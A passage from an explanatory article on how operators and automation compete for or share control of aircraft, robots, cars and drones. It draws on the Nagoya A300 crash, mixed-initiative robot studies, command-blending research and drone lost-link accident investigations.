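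When the operator and the software can each take control from the other, neither ever has to give way. Suppose the drone turns for home at 30 percent charge just as the operator spots a red jacket on its camera. She takes control and flies back toward the jacket. The charge is still below 30 percent, so the software takes control again. The jacket is still there, so she takes it back. This can continue until she gives up on the jacket or the battery runs out. Tessier and Dehais warn that such competition makes a system inefficient or even dangerous.

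Her screen may correctly show "manual" throughout her turns. But she also has to know how much authority she and the software each have, because both affect whether the drone stays in manual.

A designer could end the contest between operator and software by guaranteeing the software control whenever the battery falls below, say, 15 percent. But the joystick would then suddenly have no effect, and an operator who didn't know about the limit would probably think it was broken.

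### Nagoya, 1994

Because authority applies to one resource at a time, taking one control from a machine may leave it in charge of another. This contributed to the crash of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994. The official account is the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

The first officer was flying the approach by hand while the captain supervised. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. The lever is just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot who grips the knob moves his fingers in the direction that triggers it. Thrust increased and the aircraft leveled off above its proper path. The captain noticed within five seconds and told the first officer to disengage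 the go-around.

Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the Commission could not establish which of them had done it. They may have wanted the autopilots to bring the aircraft back to its path, but go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

Meanwhile, the first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to descend, as the captain kept telling him to. The wheel moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail's horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot could not move the elevators against his push, but it could still tilt the whole stabilizer, and it tilted it to raise the nose. Within about 18 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. At first the two effects roughly canceled out. When the first officer reduced thrust, the aircraft began to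 descend, so pushing must have seemed to work.

Sounds on the cockpit recording suggest that he also pressed the trim switch three times. This switch normally moves the stabilizer, but it has no effect while an autopilot is engaged.

After 44 seconds the first officer disconnected the autopilots, which left the stabilizer where it was. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." Six seconds later, automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, held the wheel fully forward and could not stop the climb. He then decided to go around after all and added power. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board and seriously injured the other seven, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation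 Commission.

The captain knew which mode the aircraft was in, and twice reminded the first officer that it was still in go-around. But the pilots apparently did not know how to leave the mode. They probably pressed the button for landing mode, which does not cancel a go-around. They also did not understand what pushing the wheel would do. The Commission considered three explanations for the captain's orders to push. He may not have realized that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had already left go-around mode. Or he may have believed, from his experience with the Boeing 747, that a pilot could override the autopilots by force. The A300 may have encouraged this belief, because it let pilots help the autopilot by pressing on the wheel while the aircraft was lining up with the landing beams.

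In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the first officer had pre-empted the elevators but not the stabilizer. Nothing warned the crew that they and the autopilot were working against each other. Disconnecting the autopilots gave the crew control of both surfaces, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and very low.

In most other modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. After similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, Airbus offered a modification in June 1993 that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode too, above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when a flight control computer needed repair. None needed repair before the accident. The Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented this situation. It also records that Airbus made the modification mandatory in December 1994,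 after the French authorities had ordered it.

### A controller that compares the robot with an expert

Mixed-initiative robots are designed to let the operator and the machine take control from each other, whereas the A300's designers presumably did not intend the pilot and autopilot to compete for control of the tail. Chiou and colleagues built a program called the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS) for their robot, which has two levels of autonomy: joypad driving and autonomous driving to a chosen destination. The operator can press a button to change the level at any time, and EMICS can also change it at any time.

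EMICS relies on an "expert", which is route-planning software that has the robot's position, its destination and a map without any unexpected obstacles. The expert constantly calculates how fast the robot should be moving toward the destination. EMICS subtracts the robot's actual speed (*s*<sub>R</sub>) from the expert's (*s*<sub>E</sub>) to get an error, and then smooths the error over time:

*e*<sub>t</sub> = *s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>

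*E*<sub>t</sub> = 0.06 *e*<sub>t</sub> + 0.94 *E*<sub>t−1</sub>

Each new reading counts for only 6 percent of the smoothed error, so a brief pause barely changes it. In the original version, EMICS changed the level of autonomy when the smoothed error passed 0.07 meters per second. A robot that stands still has the maximum error, 0.1. If its smoothed error started at zero, it would pass the threshold at the twentieth reading.

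Chiou and colleagues chose these numbers using data from an earlier experiment in which operators had made all the switches themselves. They replayed those drives through the program and kept the settings that best matched the moments when people had switched. The program still switched far too often in a pilot test, so they replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, which grades an error as small, medium or large with overlapping boundaries, and added a rule about context. EMICS now switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably being backed out of a tight spot.

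When the robot makes poor progress, EMICS switches control from the operator to the autonomous software, or from the software to the operator. It announces each change with an alarm, a synthetic voice that names the new level, and an on-screen message. Operators were therefore much less likely to miss a transition than the people who overlooked the flashing word "Supervised".

### The conflict for control

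Chiou and colleagues first tested EMICS in simulation. Sixteen people drove a robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial sensor noise hampered the autonomous software. In another, the participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which hampered their driving. The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, searched three areas for hazard signs and victims. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one.

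| Experiment | Who could change the level | Average time | Switches per run | Of these, by EMICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator | 419 s | 10.4 | none |
| Simulation | Both | 374 s | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulation | EMICS | 392 s | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Real robot | Nobody (joypad only) | 366 s | none | none |
| Real robot | Operator | 328 s | 9.1 | none |
| Real robot | Both | 350 s | 15.1 | 3.4 |

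In the simulation, people were fastest when both the operator and the machine could switch the level of autonomy. Practice may explain part of this, because the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier. With the real robot, operators who made all the switches themselves were clearly faster than with the joypad alone. When EMICS could switch too, their average time was between these two and did not differ significantly from either.

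Chiou and colleagues blame a "conflict for control". The expert's route led to the middle of each room, but some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or needed several attempts to get past a box in a doorway. EMICS detected poor progress and switched to autonomy. The participants had not finished, so they switched back. This had rarely happened in the simulation, because the task gave people little reason to leave the direct route.

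The researchers did not count these conflicts, but the number of switches fits their explanation. Runs in which both could switch had six more switches than operator-only runs. EMICS made 3.4 of the switches, so the operators must have pressed the button about 2.6 more times than when they had sole control. Many participants also said that EMICS felt intrusive at times or kept them from driving freely. Runs in which EMICS switched more often took longer, but the conflict may have slowed people down, or EMICS may have intervened more for those who were already struggling.

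According to Chiou and colleagues, the underlying problem was that EMICS had no information about what the operator intended. It could not tell whether a participant had left the robot standing to draw on the floor plan, in which case taking over would help, or had stopped to read a sign, in which case it would annoy them. Participants could hear that the level had changed but did not know why, so they had to wait to see what the robot did before they could tell a useful intervention from a mistaken one.

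### Attempts to reduce the conflict

Chiou and colleagues proposed giving the switching program more context, having it explain its switches, or letting it negotiate with the operator. A version of EMICS that negotiates with the operator followed in 2022. It avoided conflicts over control, and the robot had fewer collisions than with the original.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes HierEMICS, a program given more context about the operator's attention and intent. It also ranks its switching rules by how critical each situation is. Thirteen people used both HierEMICS and EMICS in a simulated disaster. They had fewer conflicts, switches and collisions with HierEMICS, but there was no significant difference in the time taken. This supports the idea that ignorance of intent causes much of the conflict, although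 the ranking of the rules may also have helped.

Conflict can also fall when a program does not infer the operator's intent. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) divided a simulated robot's route into stretches, some with rough ground, sensor noise or both. When the robot enters a stretch, their program looks up how well it has performed in those conditions at each level of autonomy and selects the better level. EMICS, by contrast, switches levels only after progress has become poor.

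Ramesh and colleagues told their 15 participants that neither the human nor the program had final authority. They asked participants to say "conflict" whenever they disagreed with a switch. The experimenter also counted a conflict whenever a participant reversed a switch within two seconds. In the 14 usable data sets, participants had significantly fewer conflicts with the predictive program than with EMICS, and they had a better experience with it. Total times did not differ significantly.

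One reason may be that the predictive program switches in response to the terrain, which the operator can often see, rather than her driving. Stopping the robot in front of a sign therefore does not trigger a switch. However, the researchers had entered the conditions for each stretch by hand. In an unfamiliar building, the program would have to detect them with its own sensors, and its mistakes might bring back some of the conflict. The two-second window would also miss slower disputes. Chiou and colleagues suspected that the disputes in their study took several seconds, so the count depends partly on whether participants remembered to speak up.

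*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines several kinds of signal to estimate what the operator of a remote manipulator is trying to do, and adjusts the level of autonomy accordingly. It warns that methods based on performance alone may clash with the operator's intentions, as EMICS did. It still describes how to anticipate intent accurately as an open question.

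Other researchers focus on whether a switch is worth making. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes strategies that weigh the quality of each side's decisions against the delay and coordination that a transfer would involve. Under such a strategy, the software might leave the operator in control at the hazard sign, because the few seconds it could save would not justify two changes of control. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, similarly argue that much depends on when the operator intervenes and how engaged she is at the time.

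### Which side should win?

A simpler remedy is a fixed rule about who wins. Each rule prevents some struggles, but each also makes a particular mistake more likely.

| Rule | Belief it invites | How the belief can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | "If I touch the controls, I have the vehicle" | Her input takes over one control but not another, or works in some modes only |
| The machine always wins | "The controls have failed" | The software is ignoring her on purpose |
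| The last command wins | "It is still doing what I told it" | The software has given a newer command |
| After a switch, nobody can switch again for a set time | "That's settled" | The time runs out and the software takes over again |

If the operator's input always overrides the software, she can stop a machine that is making a mistake, but she can also take control by accident. If she brushes against the joystick while reaching for a map, the software disengages, and the drone has no pilot until she notices. The Nagoya crash shows what can happen when people trust this rule where it does not apply. A hard push on the control column disconnected the A300's autopilot in most modes, so a pilot could easily have learned that it always did.

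If only the machine can change the level of autonomy, the operator doesn't have to decide when to switch. In the simulation, participants rated their workload lowest when EMICS alone could change the level, at 29 points out of 100, compared with 33 when both could switch and 44 when only the participant could. They also had very few switches to keep track of. But in the university building, this rule would have stopped people from going up to a sign to read it. They might have mistaken this for a fault, as the Ressac team did when their helicopter flew to the wrong waypoint. The rule can also encourage operators to neglect the robot. One participant, who had used EMICS in the simulation, expected the robot to "do something meaningful" even if left completely alone, but it needed a driver whenever the sensors were noisy.

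EMICS normally follows the rule that the last command wins. This suits an operator who is watching one robot and hears every announcement. If she is watching three drones, the most recent command to any one of them may be several minutes old and may not be hers. The rule is also risky when the operator and the software act at almost the same moment. If one button toggles between manual and autonomous control, and the software switches the drone to manual half a second before the operator presses the button to take over, her press returns the drone to autonomous control.

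A lockout is meant to stop such rapid exchanges, and EMICS had a limited one in Chiou and colleagues' experiments. After every switch, it restarted its running average and could not switch again for a couple of seconds. The conflict persisted because reading a sign or squeezing past a box takes longer than that. A 30-second lockout might have been enough, but during that time EMICS could not have helped an operator who had turned away to draw on the floor plan. If the lockout also applied to the operator, she could not stop a robot that was about to hit something.

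Some designs avoid this conflict by having the machine give up control. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, a robot that needs an operator to choose a measuring position suspends its mission-level autonomy and waits for an answer. It cannot take control back while the operator decides, but if the operator doesn't realize it is waiting, it will stand idle, as the simulated search robots did when their supervisors didn't notice they had finished.

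Designers can also combine the rules, for example by giving the software priority when a collision is imminent and the operator priority at all other times. This is probably safer than any single rule, since a person cannot react in time to a branch half a meter away. But the effect of pushing the joystick then depends on a distance that the software measures and the operator may not see. Who has priority thus becomes another mode, which the operator can mistake in the same ways as any other.

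## Blending operator and machine commands

Each of these priority rules gives a control to one side at a time. Under shared control, the operator and the software can both steer at once. The usual method is linear blending, a weighted average of their commands:

*u* = (1 − α)*u*<sub>h</sub> + α*u*<sub>r</sub>

Here *u*<sub>h</sub> is the operator's command, *u*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's, and *u* is the command that the vehicle carries out. The weight α, from 0 to 1, is the robot's share. If the operator commands 4 meters per second, the drone's software commands 2, and α is 0.25, the drone flies at 3.5. Switching between manual and autonomous control is the special case in which α jumps between 0 and 1.

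Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, argue that α should depend on context, including the robot's confidence in its guess about what the user is trying to do. An earlier short paper, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, uses a simple measure of this confidence:

*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*)

Here *d* is the distance from the user's position to the guessed target, and *D* is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If *D* is 50 centimeters, confidence is 0.2 at 40 centimeters from the target and 0.8 at 10. A second function turns confidence into α. In a "timid" version, α rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the user always keeps some influence. In an "aggressive" version, the robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

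In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013) tested timid and aggressive help with eight students, who steered a robot's arm by moving their own. The goal was always the farther of two objects. The robot had the correct goal in half the trials and assumed the user wanted the closer object in the rest. Timid help worked better when the robot was wrong. When the robot was right and the object was hard to reach, every participant was faster with aggressive help. The researchers estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases, though eight people are too few for a precise figure. Distance is also a crude measure of confidence, because passing close to one object on the way to another raises the robot's confidence in the wrong goal.

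### Two safe commands and a collision

Linear blending works only if a command halfway between two good ones is also good. Suppose the operator is flying the second drone forward at 2 meters per second, with a tree 10 meters ahead. She commands 1 meter per second to the left, and the software commands 1 meter per second to the right. If right is positive and α is 0.5, the sideways command is

*u* = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

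and the drone hits the tree five seconds later. Many other weights are no better. If the drone has to move 2 meters sideways to clear the tree, it needs a sideways speed of at least 0.4 meters per second. The blend reaches that speed only if α is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Either side alone would have missed the tree easily.

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) attributes this failure to averaging a single operator plan with a single machine plan, when each side might accept several plans. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) contains a theorem that linear blending is suboptimal whenever the model of the operator or the machine has more than one likely future.

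A common safeguard, ignoring unsafe human commands, would not help at the tree because the operator's command is safe and only the average is dangerous. Trautman adds that this safeguard can block good commands. In his example, a crowd stands between a robot and a service elevator. The operator hears another elevator arriving and knows that the crowd is about to leave, so she tells the robot to go straight ahead. The software detects only the people in the way, so it overrides her.

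Another remedy is to let the human decide whenever there is a real choice. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes an arbitration program trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The program gives the human more authority at decision points, such as where there are two ways around an obstacle. At the tree, α would fall and the drone would go left.

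### Choosing a path that suits both sides

Trautman's own alternative, generalized shared control, does not average commands. It uses a joint probability distribution over the future paths of the operator (*h*), the robot (*f*<sup>R</sup>) and the obstacles (*f*), given all the measurements so far (*z*). The program looks for the most probable combination,

(*h*, *f*<sup>R</sup>, *f*)\* = arg max *p*(*h*, *f*<sup>R</sup>, *f* | *z*),

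and the robot takes the next step of its own path in that combination.

At the tree, suppose the software gives its path to the right a probability of 0.55 and its path to the left 0.45. It estimates from the operator's joystick input that she wants to go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. For simplicity, suppose it also rules out any combination in which the two disagree. Going left then scores 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, and going right scores 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. Flying straight on scores almost nothing, because the software gives a path through a tree almost no probability. The drone goes left, as the operator wants, even though the software alone rated the path to the right slightly higher.

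Trautman proves that this method is optimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, but the proof is only as useful as the probability model. Nobody knows the true joint distribution in advance, so designers must approximate it, including how the operator and the machine influence each other. His comparisons with linear blending are thought experiments, so they show how it can fail but not how often.

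The method can still overrule a person. In another of his examples, a driver looks up from a phone, panics and jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic. The software has no path in that direction, so it ignores the driver. This is the right outcome, but a driver who did not know the rule might well think the steering had failed.

### Agreeing with a movement without knowing who chose it

Trautman suggests that his method might also reduce mode confusion. He writes that disagreement "logically precedes mode confusion", because a pilot who agrees with what the autopilot is doing is not confused. By mode confusion he means that the autopilot does something the pilot does not understand, which is closer to an automation surprise. His claim is plausible for surprises, but a false belief about the mode can precede any disagreement. The Ressac team disagreed with its software about the next waypoint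 only because a hidden transition had already made the team's belief false. Degani wrongly believed for ten miles that his cruise control was off, and had no disagreement with it during that time.

Blending can also leave a person wrong about who chose a movement, even when they agree with it. Some participants in Dragan and colleagues' experiment followed the robot's motion in the aggressive version without realizing that they were not in control. This can happen because, in the formula, *u* is the same for every value of α when *u*<sub>h</sub> and *u*<sub>r</sub> are equal, so the person cannot tell from the movement how much of it came from the machine.

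People can feel more in control when a machine ignores some of their commands. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly toward the square, the computer ignored any key press that would turn it away. It discarded about a third of all key presses at the shortest delay and half at the longest. At the two longer delays, participants finished faster with this help and rated their control higher. Only one participant noticed what the computer was doing. At 100 milliseconds, the help made no significant difference to the ratings, perhaps because participants could still connect each key press with its effect.

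The computer in this experiment vetoed commands instead of averaging them, but *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* reports a similar result with guiding forces. Participants felt more in control when a force guided them correctly than when it disturbed them, even though they contributed less of the movement themselves.

This belief is harmless while the software keeps helping. But an operator who thinks she has been steering a drone between trees by herself may fly faster. If the software's confidence in its estimate of her goal then drops, α falls and the drone follows her joystick much more literally.

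With switching, there is a moment when the operator can notice the change, and EMICS could mark it with an alarm. Blending removes that moment because the transition is gradual. Suppose α climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 over ten seconds while the software's own command is to hover. A joystick push for 1 meter per second produces 0.8 meters per second at the start and 0.2 at the end. The operator might attribute the slowdown to wind. If the drone then drifts into a branch, investigators cannot tell from its path whether the operator or the software was responsible. They would need a record of both commands and of α.

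Designers who want operators to feel in control may make mode confusion worse. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* recommends letting operators work the controls continuously, even if the output does not entirely reflect their input, and using automation to improve their performance. This may make the work more satisfying, but it could also mislead operators about who is steering.

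### Feeling the machine's command through the stick

Force feedback is one way to show operators what the machine is contributing. In haptic shared control, a motor pushes on the joystick, steering wheel or pedal while the operator uses it. The vehicle follows the position of the control, so the operator can feel both the final command and the machine's part in it.

At the tree, the operator would push the joystick left and feel it push back to the right. If the two forces balanced, the stick would stay in the middle and the drone would still fly straight ahead. But she would feel the opposing force at once and could push harder, if the designers had made the motor weak enough for her to overpower.

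Abbink has worked on such controls for cars, including a gas pedal that pushes back when the driver gets too close to the vehicle ahead. In de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, he argues that continuous forces let drivers feel the automation's limits, build an accurate mental model of it, and correct it without switching it off. He compares this to riding a horse, in which rider and animal learn about each other through touch.

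De Winter replies in the same article that the forces may be too weak to feel, for example when the driver is already following the automation's path closely or holding the wheel loosely. Drivers therefore cannot rely on the forces to tell whether the system is on, which risks mode confusion. He points out that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers in this way, also needs status lights. Like blending, force feedback reveals the machine's contribution when its commands differ from the driver's, but much less when they match.

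A drone operator's joystick has no mechanical connection to the drone, so any force based on the drone's sensors depends on data sent over the radio link. With a two-second delay, she might feel a push away from a tree that the drone had already passed. She also has to keep a hand on the stick, which makes it hard to follow three drones by touch.

### Sharing or trading control of a car

The article grew out of the three researchers' classroom debates over ten years. Abbink argues that drivers should share control for as long as they remain responsible for correcting the automation. His main evidence is a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, but all those who had handed over the steering ran off the road. He accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to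 take responsibility for it.

De Winter argues that shared control still allows human error and provides little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimeters from the lane center with haptic help and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 kilometers per hour instead of 106.

His strongest numbers come from a simulator experiment on emergency steering around a pedestrian. He uses the experiment's crash rates to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 such emergencies if the automation steered correctly 99 percent of the time and into oncoming traffic the other 1 percent.

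| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong forces | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak forces | 228 |

He calculates that automation alone would still do best if it were right only 75 percent of the time. Abbink would leave such systems out of the comparison because they act only in the last moment before a crash, when a person can do little. De Winter calls this protecting an argument by excluding the counterexample. Abbink's objection still has some force, since a system that acts for a second in an emergency gives a driver little opportunity to become inattentive beforehand.

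Petermeijer, the moderator, finds that the two are considering different driving environments. De Winter's argument suits simple ones such as highways, where the automation rarely fails and can warn the driver well before a takeover. Abbink's suits moderately complex ones, where failures are harder to foresee and the driver has to correct them immediately. In very complex environments, such as a crowded city center, even shared control is unsuitable and people have to drive manually. The three say they agree on this, but they based their performance curves on reasoning, not measurements, and few experiments have directly compared shared and traded control. Petermeijer also notes that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged, and drivers could hold the wheel without paying attention.

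If the same pattern holds for drones, the operator should trade control with a drone crossing an open field and share it with one flying under trees. She would then have to keep track of which arrangement applied to each drone.

### Showing the machine's guess

Besides making its commands felt, a machine can display the goal it has inferred. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (June 2026). Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a game controller while software used their joystick movements and a camera on the arm to guess which object they wanted. The software blended its commands with theirs by the linear formula, raising α as its confidence grew. In one task, participants put groceries on two shelves. In the other, they picked three items out of a cluttered set and sorted them into recycling bins.

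Each participant did both tasks under six conditions and chose a favorite after each task. The software worked identically in the five conditions that used it.

| Condition | What participants saw or heard | Favorite for shelving | Favorite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing | 4% | 8% |
| Blending without feedback | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the guessed object | 24% | 48% |
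| Rich visual | Boxes around all candidates, with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse auditory | A voice naming each new guess | 12% | 16% |
| Rich auditory | A voice naming likely objects and their scores | 0% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the software's guess matched the participant's assigned goal and reduced the number of times the guess changed. They did not differ significantly on either measure, so naming the guessed object was enough. Effects on trust were weaker, and only the sparse visual display raised it significantly above blending without feedback. That increase occurred only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

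Since the software was the same throughout, feedback must have improved its guesses by changing how people moved the joystick. An experiment by Dragan and colleagues supports this. Four people saw the robot's guesses during training and learned to exaggerate their movements toward the intended object, which made their goals slightly easier to predict afterwards.

Belsare and colleagues did not test whether participants could tell their own contribution from the machine's. Their displays showed the goal but not α. Participants could have inferred something about α from the confidence scores in the rich versions, since α rose with confidence, but one participant reported not looking at the numbers during the sorting task.

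Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) came closer to such a test in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. They had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can twice in a row and then say which attempt had involved more help. α was fixed during each attempt and was sometimes the same for both. When the two values differed by 0.2 or more, most participants answered correctly, but when they differed by 0.1, most thought the help was equal. On average, participants got three of five comparisons right.

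These participants could therefore often detect a change in the machine's share, but they were not asked to estimate the share itself. They also compared whole attempts, each with a constant α, whereas an operator whose α drifts during a flight has no second attempt to compare it with.

Participants in this study felt less in control as α rose, whereas those steering the dot had felt more in control with help. One likely reason is that Collier and colleagues had explained the blending beforehand and given participants practice with it. In the dot experiment, help also increased the feeling of control only at delays of 400 milliseconds or more. An operator flying a robot over a slow radio link may therefore be worse at sensing how much the machine is contributing than someone sitting next to a robot arm.

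Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring a person's sense of control through the angle between the commanded movement and the actual one. At the tree, the operator commands 2 meters per second forward and 1 to the left, but the drone flies straight ahead, so the angle is about 27 degrees. Software could calculate this angle continuously and warn her when it grew. But the angle is zero whenever the drone moves in the direction she commands, so it cannot show that she has misjudged who is steering.

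Neither study used an assistant that had learned its movements from examples or by trial and error. Collier and colleagues' robot always pulled in a straight line toward a known target, so participants could learn what its help felt like. Belsare and colleagues trained the software that recognized objects but used a fixed rule to blend commands. A learned assistant might help differently each time, which would probably make its contribution harder to recognize.

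## Lost links and failsafe behavior that operators misjudge

Shared and traded control both depend on a working connection. In a lost link, an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio or satellite connection to the control station, and the operator can no longer steer or command it. The vehicle then starts a failsafe, a behavior the software triggers automatically when it detects a fault or limit. Designers wrote the failsafe's rules, and somebody usually chose its settings before takeoff, so the operator has to predict from memory what the vehicle will do.

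A drone operator who loses the radio link gets less help than an airline pilot in tracking mode changes. A cockpit display can show a change of mode, even if the crew miss it, but a drone without a link cannot report one. The operator's screen may go on showing the last mode and position it received. The change to the failsafe is therefore a hidden transition, however good the mode display is, unless the ground station runs the same timer as the drone and shows what the drone should be doing.

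### From lost signal to landing

Suppose the operator's first drone is hovering 800 meters from its launch point, 30 meters above the ground, when its link fails. The software waits a few seconds, because many dropouts are brief. The drone then climbs to clear any trees on the way, flies home in a straight line and lands.

| Stage | Time it takes | Time since the link failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the signal to return | 5 s | 5 s |
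| Climb from 30 to 60 meters at 3 meters per second | 10 s | 15 s |
| Fly 800 meters at 10 meters per second | 80 s | 95 s |
| Descend 60 meters at 1.5 meters per second | 40 s | 135 s |

After one minute, the drone should be 350 meters from the launch point. To work this out, the operator has to know how long the drone waits, its return height, both speeds and the position of "home". If she thinks the drone is set to hover until the link is restored, she will look for it 450 meters from where it is.

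Another rule determines what the drone does if the link recovers on the way home. It might resume its search, continue home until the operator orders something else, or obey her joystick at once. If she expects it to obey the joystick but it is set to continue home, she may think the joystick is broken.

### The same loss under different settings

These rules vary considerably between aircraft, as investigations of three 2016 accidents show. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes two of the aircraft in *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) and *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017). The Air Accident Investigation Unit (Belgium) describes the third in *Accident to a UAV Navigation Atlantic/Oculus at Dizy-le-Gros, France* (2017).

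| Aircraft | Wait after losing the link | What it should then do | What the operator can do once the link works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor 55, a helicopter | 2 s in manual flight, 10 s in automatic flight | Fly to its programmed home position | Select "hold" or "manual" at the ground station |
| Oculus, a fixed-wing drone | 5 s, adjustable | Fly at full throttle to a preset altitude, then begin an automatic landing | Interrupt the landing and fly by hand |
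| Stalker XE, during a vertical launch | 5 s | Return to the launch point, descend and land | Select "abort", which orders the same return and landing |

A seven-second dropout would make the Vapor 55 return home if the pilot was flying it manually, but not if it was following a route. The shorter wait in manual flight makes sense because nobody is steering the helicopter once the link is gone. But a pilot who had seen it fly through several short dropouts on automatic flights could easily be surprised when it returned home during a manual one.

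A single setting can also reverse what an aircraft does when it loses its link. Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, lands automatically. If the link drops during the approach, it normally abandons the landing, climbs away and follows a lost-link procedure, which ends at an emergency recovery site if the link stays down. But if the crew has already selected an override called "No Comm", the aircraft continues and lands, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016).

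Jamming can make the outcome even harder to predict, because it may affect satellite navigation as well as the radio link. If Watchkeeper loses GPS, it can calculate its position from its distance and bearing to the ground station, which it gets from the data link. If it loses the link too, it uses dead reckoning, estimating where it is from its last known position and its motion sensors. The Defence Safety Authority notes that these sensors tend to drift. To judge how close the aircraft would come to the recovery site, the crew would have to know which signals it had lost and for how long, but without a link they would have no direct way to find out.

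### A home point 1,200 kilometers away

On September 27, 2016, a pilot launched a Vapor 55, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 25 kilograms, on a test flight from a beach at Ballina, New South Wales. The pilot flew it by joystick for about seven minutes. The link failed when the helicopter was at 124 feet. It then switched to "home" mode and set off at 154 feet toward its programmed home position. It did not respond to the joystick. The pilot lost sight of it as it flew out to sea, and searchers never found it.

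The home position was in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 kilometers to the north. The mistake arose during flight planning, when the pilot copied a map image of the beach onto the ground station and entered the latitude and longitude of two points, one in the northwest and one in the southeast, so that the software could assign coordinates to the rest of the image. The ground station defaulted to north latitudes unless the user changed them, which placed the southeastern point in the northern hemisphere.

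The software therefore treated an image of one beach as a map stretching from New South Wales to north of the equator. If the second point was at about 29 degrees north instead of 29 degrees south, and the software spread the latitudes evenly over the image, an icon a fifth of the way down would be at about 17 degrees south, which is where the home position was. The pilot had dragged the home icon to a sensible place on the image, and it still looked right there.

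The pilot reported that they and an observer had checked the coordinates of every waypoint before the flight. The ground station also had a page showing the planned distance and flying time. The helicopter could stay in the air for an hour at most, so this page could have quickly revealed the error, but the operator's checklist did not include it. The manufacturer's procedure had a step for verifying the lost-link home position, but according to the operator, the manual did not explain how to do it.

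The error had no effect for seven minutes because the helicopter had found its starting position by GPS and the pilot was flying by hand, so it did not use any of the false waypoints. The home position first mattered when the link was lost, although pressing "home" with a perfect link would have had the same result. A mode display reading "home" would have been correct, but the pilot could have read and understood it and still expected the helicopter to come back to the beach.

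The ATSB first gives the delay before home mode as 30 seconds, but later says it was two seconds because the helicopter was in manual flight, and does not reconcile the figures. The manufacturer said the pilot should have selected "hold" or "manual" at the ground station, because a helicopter in home mode does not respond to the joystick until one of them is selected. The pilot said they had tried "hold", as they had been trained to do, but the ground station had no record of it.

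Neither command could have worked unless the link recovered. The last position the ground station recorded was only about 165 meters from the start, so if the link did recover, it was not for long. Nobody established why the link failed. The operator suspected a television crew's broadcast equipment 30 meters away, but the crew said they were using a satellite link that should not have interfered.

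### Commands that wait for the link, and commands that don't

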